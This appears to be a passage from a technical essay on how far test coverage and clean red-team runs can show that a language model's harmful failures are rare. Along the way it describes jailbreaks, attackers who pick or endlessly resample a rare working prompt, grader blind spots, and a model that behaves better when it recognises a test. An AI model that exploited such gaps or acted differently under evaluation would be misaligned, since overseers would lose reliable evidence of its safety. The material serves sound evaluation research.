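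Gopinath and colleagues (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion at the same conference, in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*. They compared many open-source projects, using each project's whole test suite instead of random subsets, and found that statement coverage best predicted how many mutants a suite detected.

Gopinath and Holmes later co-wrote an explanation of the conflict with Chen and colleagues, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). It argues that comparing random suites of equal size does not reflect how developers write tests. Developers add tests to exercise a new feature or reproduce a bug, and size and coverage rise together. Holding size fixed therefore removes much of the variation in coverage. In the extreme case where each new test covers exactly one new line, all suites of equal size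 have equal coverage, so no correlation with coverage can be calculated.

Chen and colleagues also describe a statistical problem with studies that ask whether a suite detects one particular fault. The answer is yes or no, so its correlation with a normally distributed score cannot exceed about 0.8. If 90 per cent of the suites detect the fault, the limit falls to 0.58. In one of their examples, 23 out of 6,068 tests expose the fault, and a random tenth of the tests has a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of the 23. The correlation between coverage and detection will therefore look weak even if coverage is as good a guide as it could be.

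This trap does not undermine the result for the five Java programs, because Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite detected. Their result is narrower than their paper's title suggests. It shows that when two randomly sampled test suites are the same size, the one with higher coverage is not reliably better. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because tests cannot find a fault in code they never run. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore recommend using coverage to find neglected parts of a program, not as a target.

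### From statements to neurons

The code that runs a neural network performs almost the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single prompt runs nearly all of the code's statements, and full statement coverage is trivial. Inputs differ in the numbers they produce, so the closest thing to a path is the list of which ReLUs are active. A network with $k$ ReLUs can have up to $2^k$ such lists, too many to cover in a large network.

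In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced a coarser measure, *neuron coverage*, with their testing tool DeepXplore. It is the share of neurons whose activation, or output, exceeds a threshold $t$ in at least one test. For a test set $T$ and a network with $N$ neurons, where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\, i : a_i(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T \,\}\right|}{N}$$

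Suppose a network has three neurons with activations between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3/3 |

Three tests are enough for full neuron coverage. If the network makes a mistake whenever neurons 1 and 2 are both above the threshold, none of these tests reveals it. Similarly, customers A and B missed the fault in the pharmacy's program because neither combined a low weight with an age over 70.

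*K-multisection neuron coverage* is a finer measure. It divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal intervals and measures the share of intervals that the tests reach. With $k = 5$, the three tests reach three intervals for neuron 1, three for neuron 2 and two for neuron 3, for a total of 8 out of 15, or 53 per cent.

A tester must first run the training data through the network to find each neuron's range. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) rejected this criterion as too slow for such models. The 8,000 prompts in its experiment amounted to only 0.0002 per cent of the training data, yet their stored activations filled 5.2 terabytes.

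A criterion from 2023 called *neural coverage*, or NLC, measures how widely the activations vary. For each layer, it adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons, including each neuron with itself:

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \left|\mathrm{cov}(a_i, a_j)\right|$$

The covariance is positive if two neurons tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For the three tests above, the sum is about 0.63. A fourth test that produced the average activations of the first three would lower it to 0.47, even though adding a test cannot make a set of tests less thorough. NLC also has no score that would mean "everything tested", because it does not measure a share of a total.

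Researchers doubted neuron coverage early on. In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues reported no strong link between a test set's coverage and how many of its natural inputs the network got wrong. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage tended to produce fewer failures and make the inputs less natural. Most of this early work was on image classifiers.

### Coverage experiments on language models

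In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how such criteria perform on language models. Their main comparison applied 11 versions of the criteria to each of BERT, T5 and Llama-2, giving 33 configurations. The models have between 110 million and seven billion parameters and performed classification tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The 11 versions were neuron coverage at three thresholds, k-multisection coverage with three values of $k$, two forms of NLC, two criteria that record neurons leaving their usual range, and one based on causal links between layers.

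Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added 5,000 altered copies of one of two kinds. The first kind contained harmless noise, such as "Htow" for "How", that left the model's answers unchanged. The second kind contained changes that made the model answer wrongly, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If a coverage criterion tracks failures, coverage should rise much more when the tester adds the second kind.

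Failures raised coverage barely more than harmless noise did. On models of Llama-2's type, coverage under one of the criteria for neurons leaving their usual range rose by 22.1 percentage points with the failures and by 21.6 with the noise. Ren and colleagues give the average extra coverage from failures, compared with noise, as 0.32 per cent in their main finding and 0.28 per cent in their detailed results, while the entries in their table average 0.23 percentage points. By those entries, noise raised coverage 95 per cent as much as failures did. The difference was statistically significant for several criteria, so it is probably real, but it is far too small for a tester to judge from coverage whether new inputs have exposed anything.

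The failures also could not raise coverage on some criteria, because the original texts had already reached the maximum. For BERT, those texts alone gave 100 per cent neuron coverage at the lowest threshold.

The criteria were better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with sets of near-copies, made by slightly altering a few of those texts many times. A larger set of near-copies should score higher than a smaller one, and the varied originals should score highest. Coverage followed this order in 26 of the 33 configurations. In a similar test of balance between categories, a set of texts from two categories should score higher than a set of the same size from one category, which should score higher than a set half its size. Coverage followed this order in 30 of the 33 configurations.

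Coverage might also help a search find failures. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 variants of 1,000 texts by swapping synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. With purely random changes, 1,589 variants made the model change its answer. When the program also kept variants that raised neuron coverage and altered them further, 1,604 did, a difference that chance could easily explain. Combining three coverage criteria raised the number to 2,045, which is 4.56 percentage points more than with random changes. The paper's abstract reports this increase correctly, but its introduction gives 3.35, which does not match the results.

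The combined criteria therefore found 29 per cent more failures from the same number of variants. However, calculating coverage takes time, and Ren and colleagues give no running time for the random search. At its success rate, the random search would have needed about 2,900 more variants to find as many failures. If it can produce and test those in the time the coverage calculations take, coverage guidance brings no benefit.

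Zhou and colleagues found a much clearer contrast between ordinary questions and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The two activated different neurons, and a classifier based on these differences labelled 93.61 per cent of prompts correctly on average.

The two results are compatible. The altered texts that Ren and colleagues compared were alike except that some changed the model's answer and others didn't. Jailbreaks differ from ordinary questions in more obvious ways. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary experiment, for example, the jailbreaks were harmful requests followed by machine-generated suffixes.

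Separating known attacks from ordinary prompts helps filter messages, but it does not show that no attacks remain. The 93.61 per cent is a share of prompts that the researchers had already collected and labelled, so it does not measure how many other kinds of attack exist or whether the classifier would recognise them. The classifier might well label a successful attack as ordinary if it were phrased as a polite question in plain English.

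### Choosing what to count

A more meaningful score would measure coverage of something that matters for safety, perhaps the requirements in a specification. Tambon and colleagues apply this idea to programs that language models write from a description. They split the description into separate requirements and use a language model to work out which ones each test covers. A test counts as covering a requirement if increasing the model's attention to that requirement raises the probability it gives the test.

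In the averaging function example, this method flags the missing −1 case, which statement coverage cannot do. Tambon and colleagues also used it to write new tests for two collections of programming problems. These tests exposed 49 and 57 per cent of the faults, leaving about half undetected, whereas tests guided by code coverage exposed 18 and 24 per cent.

The same approach could show which rules in a chatbot's long policy a red team has never tried to break. It would help the pharmacy less, because its specification has only one rule and a single question about paracetamol would give full coverage.

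Red teams can also measure coverage by counting the categories of risk they test. SorryBench, a collection of more than 400 harmful prompts used in *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has 44 categories. Running every prompt covers all 44, but with only about ten prompts each. The categories also include only risks that somebody has already thought of, and estimating how many kinds of failure are missing is a separate problem.

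Some failures need several features at once. Combinatorial testing addresses this by listing the features that inputs can have and covering every combination of a chosen size. The pharmacy's program depends on three yes-or-no features, so there are eight combinations. Four customers are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Under 50 kg? | Liver disease? | Over 70? | Program's limit | Correct limit |
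|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 4 | 4 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | 2 |

Two of the four expose the fault that survived MC/DC. The reduction in tests is greater with more features. If a red team describes prompts by ten features, such as language, topic and tone, with five options for each, there are almost 9.8 million combinations but only 1,125 pairs of options. Each prompt covers 45 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen prompts can cover them all, though they could still miss a failure that requires a particular combination of options from three features.

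Testing one customer for each combination of the three features is enough for the pharmacy's program, because the program and the rule both treat customers with the same features alike. But two prompts with the same language, topic and tone can get different replies, just as one misspelt word changed a classifier's answer. One passing prompt therefore does not show that the rest of its group would pass. Covering every group with a passing test would prove that all inputs pass only if the inputs in each group always passed or failed together. By Howden's theorem, no general procedure can find a finite list of such groups, with an example from each, for every program.

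Wei and colleagues count features inside the model instead. Their method works as follows.

1. The tester runs 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, and records the activations in the model's middle layers.
2. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the 64 directions along which these activations vary most.
3. The tester measures how far each test prompt's activations lie along each direction. For a prompt $x$ with activations $h(x)$, the position along direction $v_j$ is

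$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\bigl(h(x) - \mu\bigr)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over the calibration set. A prompt covers a direction if this number exceeds a threshold. One of the method's six scores is the share of directions covered. Another is the share of the 2,016 pairs of directions that at least one prompt covers together, which applies the idea of combinatorial testing to the inside of the model.

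These scores are harder to inflate than neuron coverage. Wei and colleagues tested three models with about seven billion parameters each. When they added harmless prompts to two sets of harmful ones, the average of five neuron-level criteria rose by 21.56 and 43.26 per cent, while the average of their own six scores rose by 0.76 and 2.68 per cent. They then compared sets of 100 harmful prompts that covered either two or ten categories of risk. Their scores were 52 per cent higher for the ten-category sets, while the neuron-level criteria were 1 per cent higher.

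The scores still depend on the calibration set. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated the method on two categories of risk and tested it on two others. Prompts from the new categories scored 25 per cent lower on average than prompts from the original two. This is evidence, as they argue, that the method measures the intended concepts, but it also means that a direction affects the score only if the calibration prompts revealed it. If the tester leaves a kind of risk out of the calibration set, full coverage does not show that anyone has tested it.

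A test set with full coverage can also miss failures on familiar topics. For the model Qwen-2.5, an ordinary set of harmful prompts covered 99 to 100 per cent of the directions and, to two decimal places, all the pairs. Yet Wei and colleagues still had successful jailbreaks to add to the set. The thresholds may have been too low for this model, since Wei and colleagues used the same ones for all three models. They also propose a way to set thresholds from the calibration data. Higher thresholds would lower the score and give testers more gaps to investigate, but a full score would still not be evidence that no jailbreaks remain.

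## Statistical bounds from test runs that find nothing

A tester can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate by drawing prompts at random and counting the failures, even if there are none. A coverage score doesn't measure this rate. Calculating the bound doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it relies on three assumptions, all of which a language model can violate.

### The rule of three

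Suppose each test prompt is an independent random draw from the distribution that the claim is about, and the grader is always right. If the model fails on a share $p$ of such draws, it passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

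The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it for doctors in 1983. The 95 per cent means that a model whose failure rate is above the limit would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that the model's failure rate is below the limit.

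The table applies the rule to a service that answers 100 million queries a day.

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 574,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 143,000 |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| about 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

The number of tests in the top row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. To support its claim that fewer than one message in 100,000 gets a forbidden reply, the pharmacy needs as many clean tests as the third row lists. Even after three million clean tests, the large service could still have 100 failures a day.

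The true failure rate may be far below the upper limit, or zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes how this makes it hard for developers to compare two models. Two thousand sampled replies from each model typically contain no failures, so both models get the same upper limit, about 0.15 per cent, and the developers cannot tell whether fine-tuning made failures rarer.

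### A billion hours without a failure

The same arithmetic applies to flight software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, it would fail about once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years on one computer, or 114,155 years on ten. If the requirement were ten times looser, at one failure in a billion hours, one computer would still need about 114,000 years. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the software meets this looser requirement would take a run without failure three times as long.

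Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

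The number of faults that a red team has fixed is a poor guide to reliability. In Edward Adams's study of nine IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

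A repair also makes the earlier clean tests weaker evidence, because they were tests of a different program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the repaired software for a long time without failure. The same applies to a chatbot after its developer retrains it on the red team's successful prompts.

Language models are much easier to test in bulk than flight computers. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their billion-to-one requirement takes 1.3 years instead of a million years. Testers can also run many copies of a chatbot at once. Ten thousand copies that each answer one prompt a second would finish three billion tests in three and a half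 days, which, if none failed, would be enough to support a limit of one failure in a billion prompts.

That is still far from the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours, which at 100 million queries a day means one failure in about $4 \times 10^{15}$ queries. The same 10,000 copies would have to answer queries for about 40,000 years without a failure to support that rate.

### What the assessor believed beforehand

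A confidence limit does not give the probability that the next million replies will be safe. Calculating that requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believed about the failure rate before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who regards all failure rates as equally plausible. If the software has run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

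$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate per hour. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of another thousand. To expect a billion clean hours with even odds, the assessor must first see a billion.

For prompts, the corresponding probability of $m$ more clean replies after $n$ clean tests is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 520 clean tests, the probability that the pharmacy's chatbot answers a month's million messages without a forbidden reply is about 0.05 per cent. After three million clean tests, it is 75 per cent.

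An assessor who starts out more confident in a system needs fewer tests, but has to justify that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that the median time to the next failure is a million hours, must practically believe this before testing starts. Writing down a complete prior also tends to add assumptions that the assessor never intended.

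Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking for only part of a prior. The assessor might say, "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is no higher than $\varepsilon$", and leave the rest open. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement. For a clean run of $n$ tests and a claimed limit $p$ above $\varepsilon$, the confidence in the claim is at least

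$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where $\theta$ is the initial confidence, 0.9 in this case. The least favourable prior puts every good system exactly at $\varepsilon$ and every bad one just above $p$, where a bad system has the best chance of passing.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the formula to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They asked how many fatality-free miles would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. The classical calculation gives 275 million. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs only 69 million, while one who is only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. No number of fatality-free miles supports a limit lower than $\varepsilon$, because the assessor has given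 no reason to expect a lower rate.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the least favourable value of a prediction rather than of a limit. Suppose the pharmacy is 90 per cent sure that its failure rate is at most one in a million, and sees 10,000 clean replies. By the paper's formula, the probability that the next 10,000 will also be clean is at least 96 per cent. For the assessor with no opinion, the same test gives a probability of 50 per cent.

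Most of that difference comes from the initial 90 per cent confidence. Zhao and colleagues expect such confidence to come from a simple backup system in the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A language model's weights contain no comparable part, so an honest assessor of the model alone may start closer to 10 per cent. Conservative inference then requires more tests than the rule of three does.

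The method can also carry evidence from one version of a system to the next. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, an assessor who is certain that the new one is no worse needs no further testing. An assessor who is only 99 per cent certain needs about 19 million more clean miles. For a chatbot that changes every few weeks, this extra testing could make up most of the total. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) formalises the common practice of operating a system on a small scale at first, so that early use without mishaps can justify moderate confidence.

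### How far one result should move an opinion

A clean run can also be evidence for one hypothesis over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July paper from the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, compares a model that has harm rate $p$ with a safer one that has half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is the probability that the riskier model passes every test, divided by the probability that the safer one does:

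$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the earlier odds by $\Lambda$ gives the new odds. Suppose someone thinks the two models equally likely and then sees 520 clean replies.

| Riskier model's harm rate | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the riskier model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% |

A test run that finds no failures is strong evidence against a common failure but almost no evidence against a rare one. Kaur calculates that, for a harm rate $p$, a clean run needs about $1.39/p$ tests to halve the odds that the model is the riskier one. If nobody can run more than 100,000 tests, no benchmark can do this for harm rates below about one in 72,000. Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem, but the limit depends on the number of tests, and ten million would lower it to one in 7.2 million.

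Halving the odds is also a weak standard. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean tests for a harm rate of one in 100 and 92,097 for one in 10,000.

Kaur compares a model with a harm rate of 1 per cent to a safer one with half that rate, and argues that critics underrate clean results because 520 tests with no failures provide 1.4 times as much evidence as 520 tests with one failure. The figure is correct, but both results favour the safer model. The riskier model should fail about five times in 520 tests and the safer one two or three times, so one failure is fewer than expected from either. If the safer rate is still half the riskier one, a single failure counts against the model only when the riskier rate is below about 0.27 per cent.

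Kaur then audited eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 questions. A suite needs 299 tests to have at least a 95 per cent chance of rejecting a model with a 1 per cent harm rate, and seven of the eight have that many. None is large enough to do the same for a model with a 0.1 per cent harm rate. Such a model would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59 per cent of the time and every question in the largest suite 12 per cent of the time.

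Comparing two models is harder. If one has a harm rate of 1 per cent and the other half that, the suites would detect the difference 15 to 59 per cent of the time, and a reliable comparison needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. The audit used only the size of each suite and harm rates that Kaur assumed. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, measures how often a model refuses its 250 safe prompts, so a perfect score would be no evidence that the model refuses harmful ones.

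Skilled red-teamers can learn more from far fewer trials. For them, Kaur replaces the harm rates with two probabilities, $q_1$ that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and $q_0$ that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that if the harm rates were 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.85$, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third, because the attackers nearly always get something that counts as a success, whether or not the model is safe. Kaur's caption puts the difference between two such examples at two orders of magnitude, but at these rates a failed campaign in the first case carries only about five times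 as much evidence, measured in log-odds, as one in the second.

A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a red team's failure to find a problem reassuring. To estimate $q_1$, a developer can run the same campaign against a model known to have the problem. The pharmacy could train a copy of its chatbot to recommend an overdose in certain conversations and see how many of its pharmacists notice. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how red teams did against them. The estimate will be too high if the real model behaves better when it recognises a test. Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

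### Independent trials

The rule of three counts independent trials, and red-teamers often write prompts in families. Ten versions of one role-play script are likely to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same family. For 520 prompts in families of ten with $\rho = 0.1$, the effective number of trials is 274, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 to about 1.1 per cent. If the prompts in each family always succeed or fail together, the effective number is only 52 and the limit is 5.6 per cent.

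Kaur warns that the design effect is only a rough correction for rare events and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. For the families of ten with $\rho = 0.1$, that model gives a limit of about 0.8 per cent. Neither method can estimate $\rho$ from a run in which every test passes, because the results do not vary and so contain no information about which prompts would fail together. The tester has to take $\rho$ from other tests that produced failures.

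Sampling several responses to the same prompt raises a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. As Kaur points out, this is a rate per prompt, about 1.2 per cent, but users receive individual responses. If each of the four prompts produced at least one harmful response, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which puts the rate per response between 0.24 and 1.2 per cent.

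Testing one reply to each of many fresh prompts is the better design for a claim about replies in general, but one reply is too few to judge a particular prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 replies per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single reply matched the majority verdict 92.5 per cent of the time.

In tests of adaptive attacks and agents, a trial must cover more than a single message or task. An expert who sends 100 messages, each in response to the model's last reply, has completed one trial, not 100. An agent's tasks may also affect one another through stored memory or tools. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of independent tasks without failure, so it excludes such agents.

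### An accurate grader

If the grader catches only a share $s$ of failures, a clean report limits the rate of failures it would have caught, $ps$, to about $3/n$. The limit on all failures is therefore

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{ns}$$

When 520 tests find no failures, a grader that catches only half of failures doubles the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.15 per cent, and one that catches a tenth raises it to nearly 6 per cent.

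A tester can measure $s$ by giving the grader replies known to be forbidden. If it catches all 60 of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the share it misses. But this holds only if the 60 examples resemble the failures the chatbot would produce, and a red team that has found no failures does not know what those look like. The grader might catch every reply that mentions "ten grams" and miss every reply that says "two tablets every three hours". The pharmacy's tests would then give no upper bound on how often the chatbot gives the second kind of advice, however many tests it ran.

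False alarms are a practical problem in long runs. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000 will raise about 300 false alarms in three million tests. People have to review each one before the pharmacy can conclude that the run found no failures.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The length of the test then matters less than whether the test equipment and the grader can be trusted. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who allows some chance that test results are positively correlated, perhaps because the tests are all too easy or the grader misses failures. It shows that as clean tests accumulate, the assessor's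 conservative confidence in the software rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the pharmacy starts with three possibilities:

- The chatbot fails once in a million replies and the grader works (90 per cent).
- The chatbot fails once in a thousand and the grader works (5 per cent).
- The chatbot fails once in a thousand and the grader never notices (5 per cent).

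After 10,000 clean tests, the second possibility is almost ruled out, and the probability that the chatbot is good has risen from 90 to 95 per cent. But it falls to 87 per cent after a million clean tests and 47 per cent after three million, because even the good chatbot would probably have failed at least once by then, while a broken grader would never record a failure.

The decline depends on the pharmacy assigning zero probability to the chatbot never failing. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which allowing for that possibility removes much of the problem. Even so, a tester who sees an implausibly long run without failures should check the grader before running more tests, for instance by mixing known failures into the outputs it grades.

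### Test prompts that resemble real ones

A failure rate belongs to a model together with the people who use it. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. Zhao writes the failure probability as

$$\sum_x O(x)\,P(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in use and $O(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. The same model can have a different rate for every group of users, even when $O$ does not change.

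Suppose the pharmacy tests its chatbot on three million of last year's messages and sees no failures. In January a new cold remedy containing paracetamol goes on sale. The chatbot does not count the paracetamol in it, so it gives forbidden advice whenever a customer mentions the remedy. None of last year's messages mention it, so the limit of one failure in a million was correct for those messages. The failure rate now equals the share of customers who ask about the remedy, which could be 5 per cent or even 100 per cent.

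A clean run on one distribution therefore gives no limit for another, unless the tester can bound how much the two differ. If no message is more than $w$ times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $w$ times the rate in the test. With $w = 10$, three million clean tests would still support a limit of ten in a million. No finite $w$ holds for the new remedy, because it went from never appearing to appearing often.

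Public benchmarks are not drawn from ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This difference is expected, since the benchmarks were designed to provoke failures. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmark prompts resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

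Testers can include extra difficult prompts and still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use if they correct for the oversampling. If a type of prompt is 100 times as common in the test as in use, each failure on it counts one hundredth as much. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this method to variations of school mathematics problems, using a program that learns where a model's mistakes are concentrated and samples more heavily there. The correction requires knowing how common each type of prompt is in use, and it cannot account for types that the test never includes.

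### Attackers choose their prompts

An attacker is an extreme case of a changed distribution. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ elicits a forbidden reply. Ordinary customers encounter the average of $p(x)$, weighted by how often they send each prompt. An attacker who knows the worst prompt encounters the maximum:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,p(x) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \max_x p(x)$$

A low average failure rate puts almost no limit on the failure rate of the worst single message. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the chatbot fail, but customers type it only once in a billion messages. Three million random tests then have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, and the pharmacy's claim of a failure rate below one in a million can still be true. If the attacker posts the phrase online, ordinary customers may start typing it too, and the claim would then be false for them as well.

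Measured differences between prompts can be nearly this large. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimated how often a model responded safely to each prompt in JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. It found a 90 per cent probability that at least one prompt got a safe response less than 2 per cent of the time. An attacker who sent that prompt would get a harmful reply almost every time, regardless of the model's average across prompts.

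Attackers can also keep repeating a prompt that rarely works. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers prompts that produce an unsafe reply about once in a million samples. A tester who samples ten replies has a one in 100,000 chance of seeing an unsafe one, while an attacker who automates a million attempts has a 63 per cent chance.

The pharmacy can put an upper limit on how often attackers succeed if it treats each attacker's whole campaign as one trial. If its ten pharmacists worked independently and all failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate of similar attackers is 26 per cent. Bringing the limit below 5 per cent would take 59 failed campaigns. That limit would apply only to people with the pharmacists' skills, time and tools, and it would no longer hold once attackers learned a method that none of the 59 had tried.

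## Forecasts of rare failures from limited samples

Running $n$ tests without a failure is not enough to show that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To draw conclusions about rarer failures, a tester needs more information from each test, an assumption about untried prompts, or both. A prompt that got a safe reply may still have had a one in 10,000 chance of getting a forbidden one, and testers can sometimes get more information by measuring that chance. They usually assume that these chances follow a regular pattern, which they can extend to a larger number of prompts.

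### Extending the line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw $m$ prompts at random from the distribution expected after release, and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
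3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share $S$ of tested prompts that score at least as high, which is $1/m$ for the highest, $2/m$ for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\log S = a\psi + b$.
5. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score there back to a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

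The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts.

This forecast assumes a straight line. According to extreme value theory, the highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three families of curves. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is almost straight when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues chose it by analogy with training, where a model's average error falls in a similar pattern as developers use more computation. Picking the most effective of $n$ prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but it does not prove that real prompts follow it, or that 1,000 prompts are enough to reach the part of the distribution where the theory applies.

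Suppose the pharmacy takes 1,000 customer messages and calculates the probability that its chatbot answers each with a particular forbidden sentence. It multiplies the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, so it doesn't need to sample any replies. The highest probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million, with the other eight on the line between them.

| Share of messages at or above this level | Elicitation probability | $-\log p$ | $\psi$ |
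|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% | 2.7 | −1.00 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of messages raises the score by about 0.41, which divides $-\log p$ by 1.5. The worst of a month's million messages should produce the forbidden sentence about 6.5 per cent of the time. Adding up the forecast chances for all the messages gives roughly a 70 per cent probability that at least one customer receives it that month. If the pharmacy had only sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 messages and seen no failures, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 3,000 forbidden replies a month.

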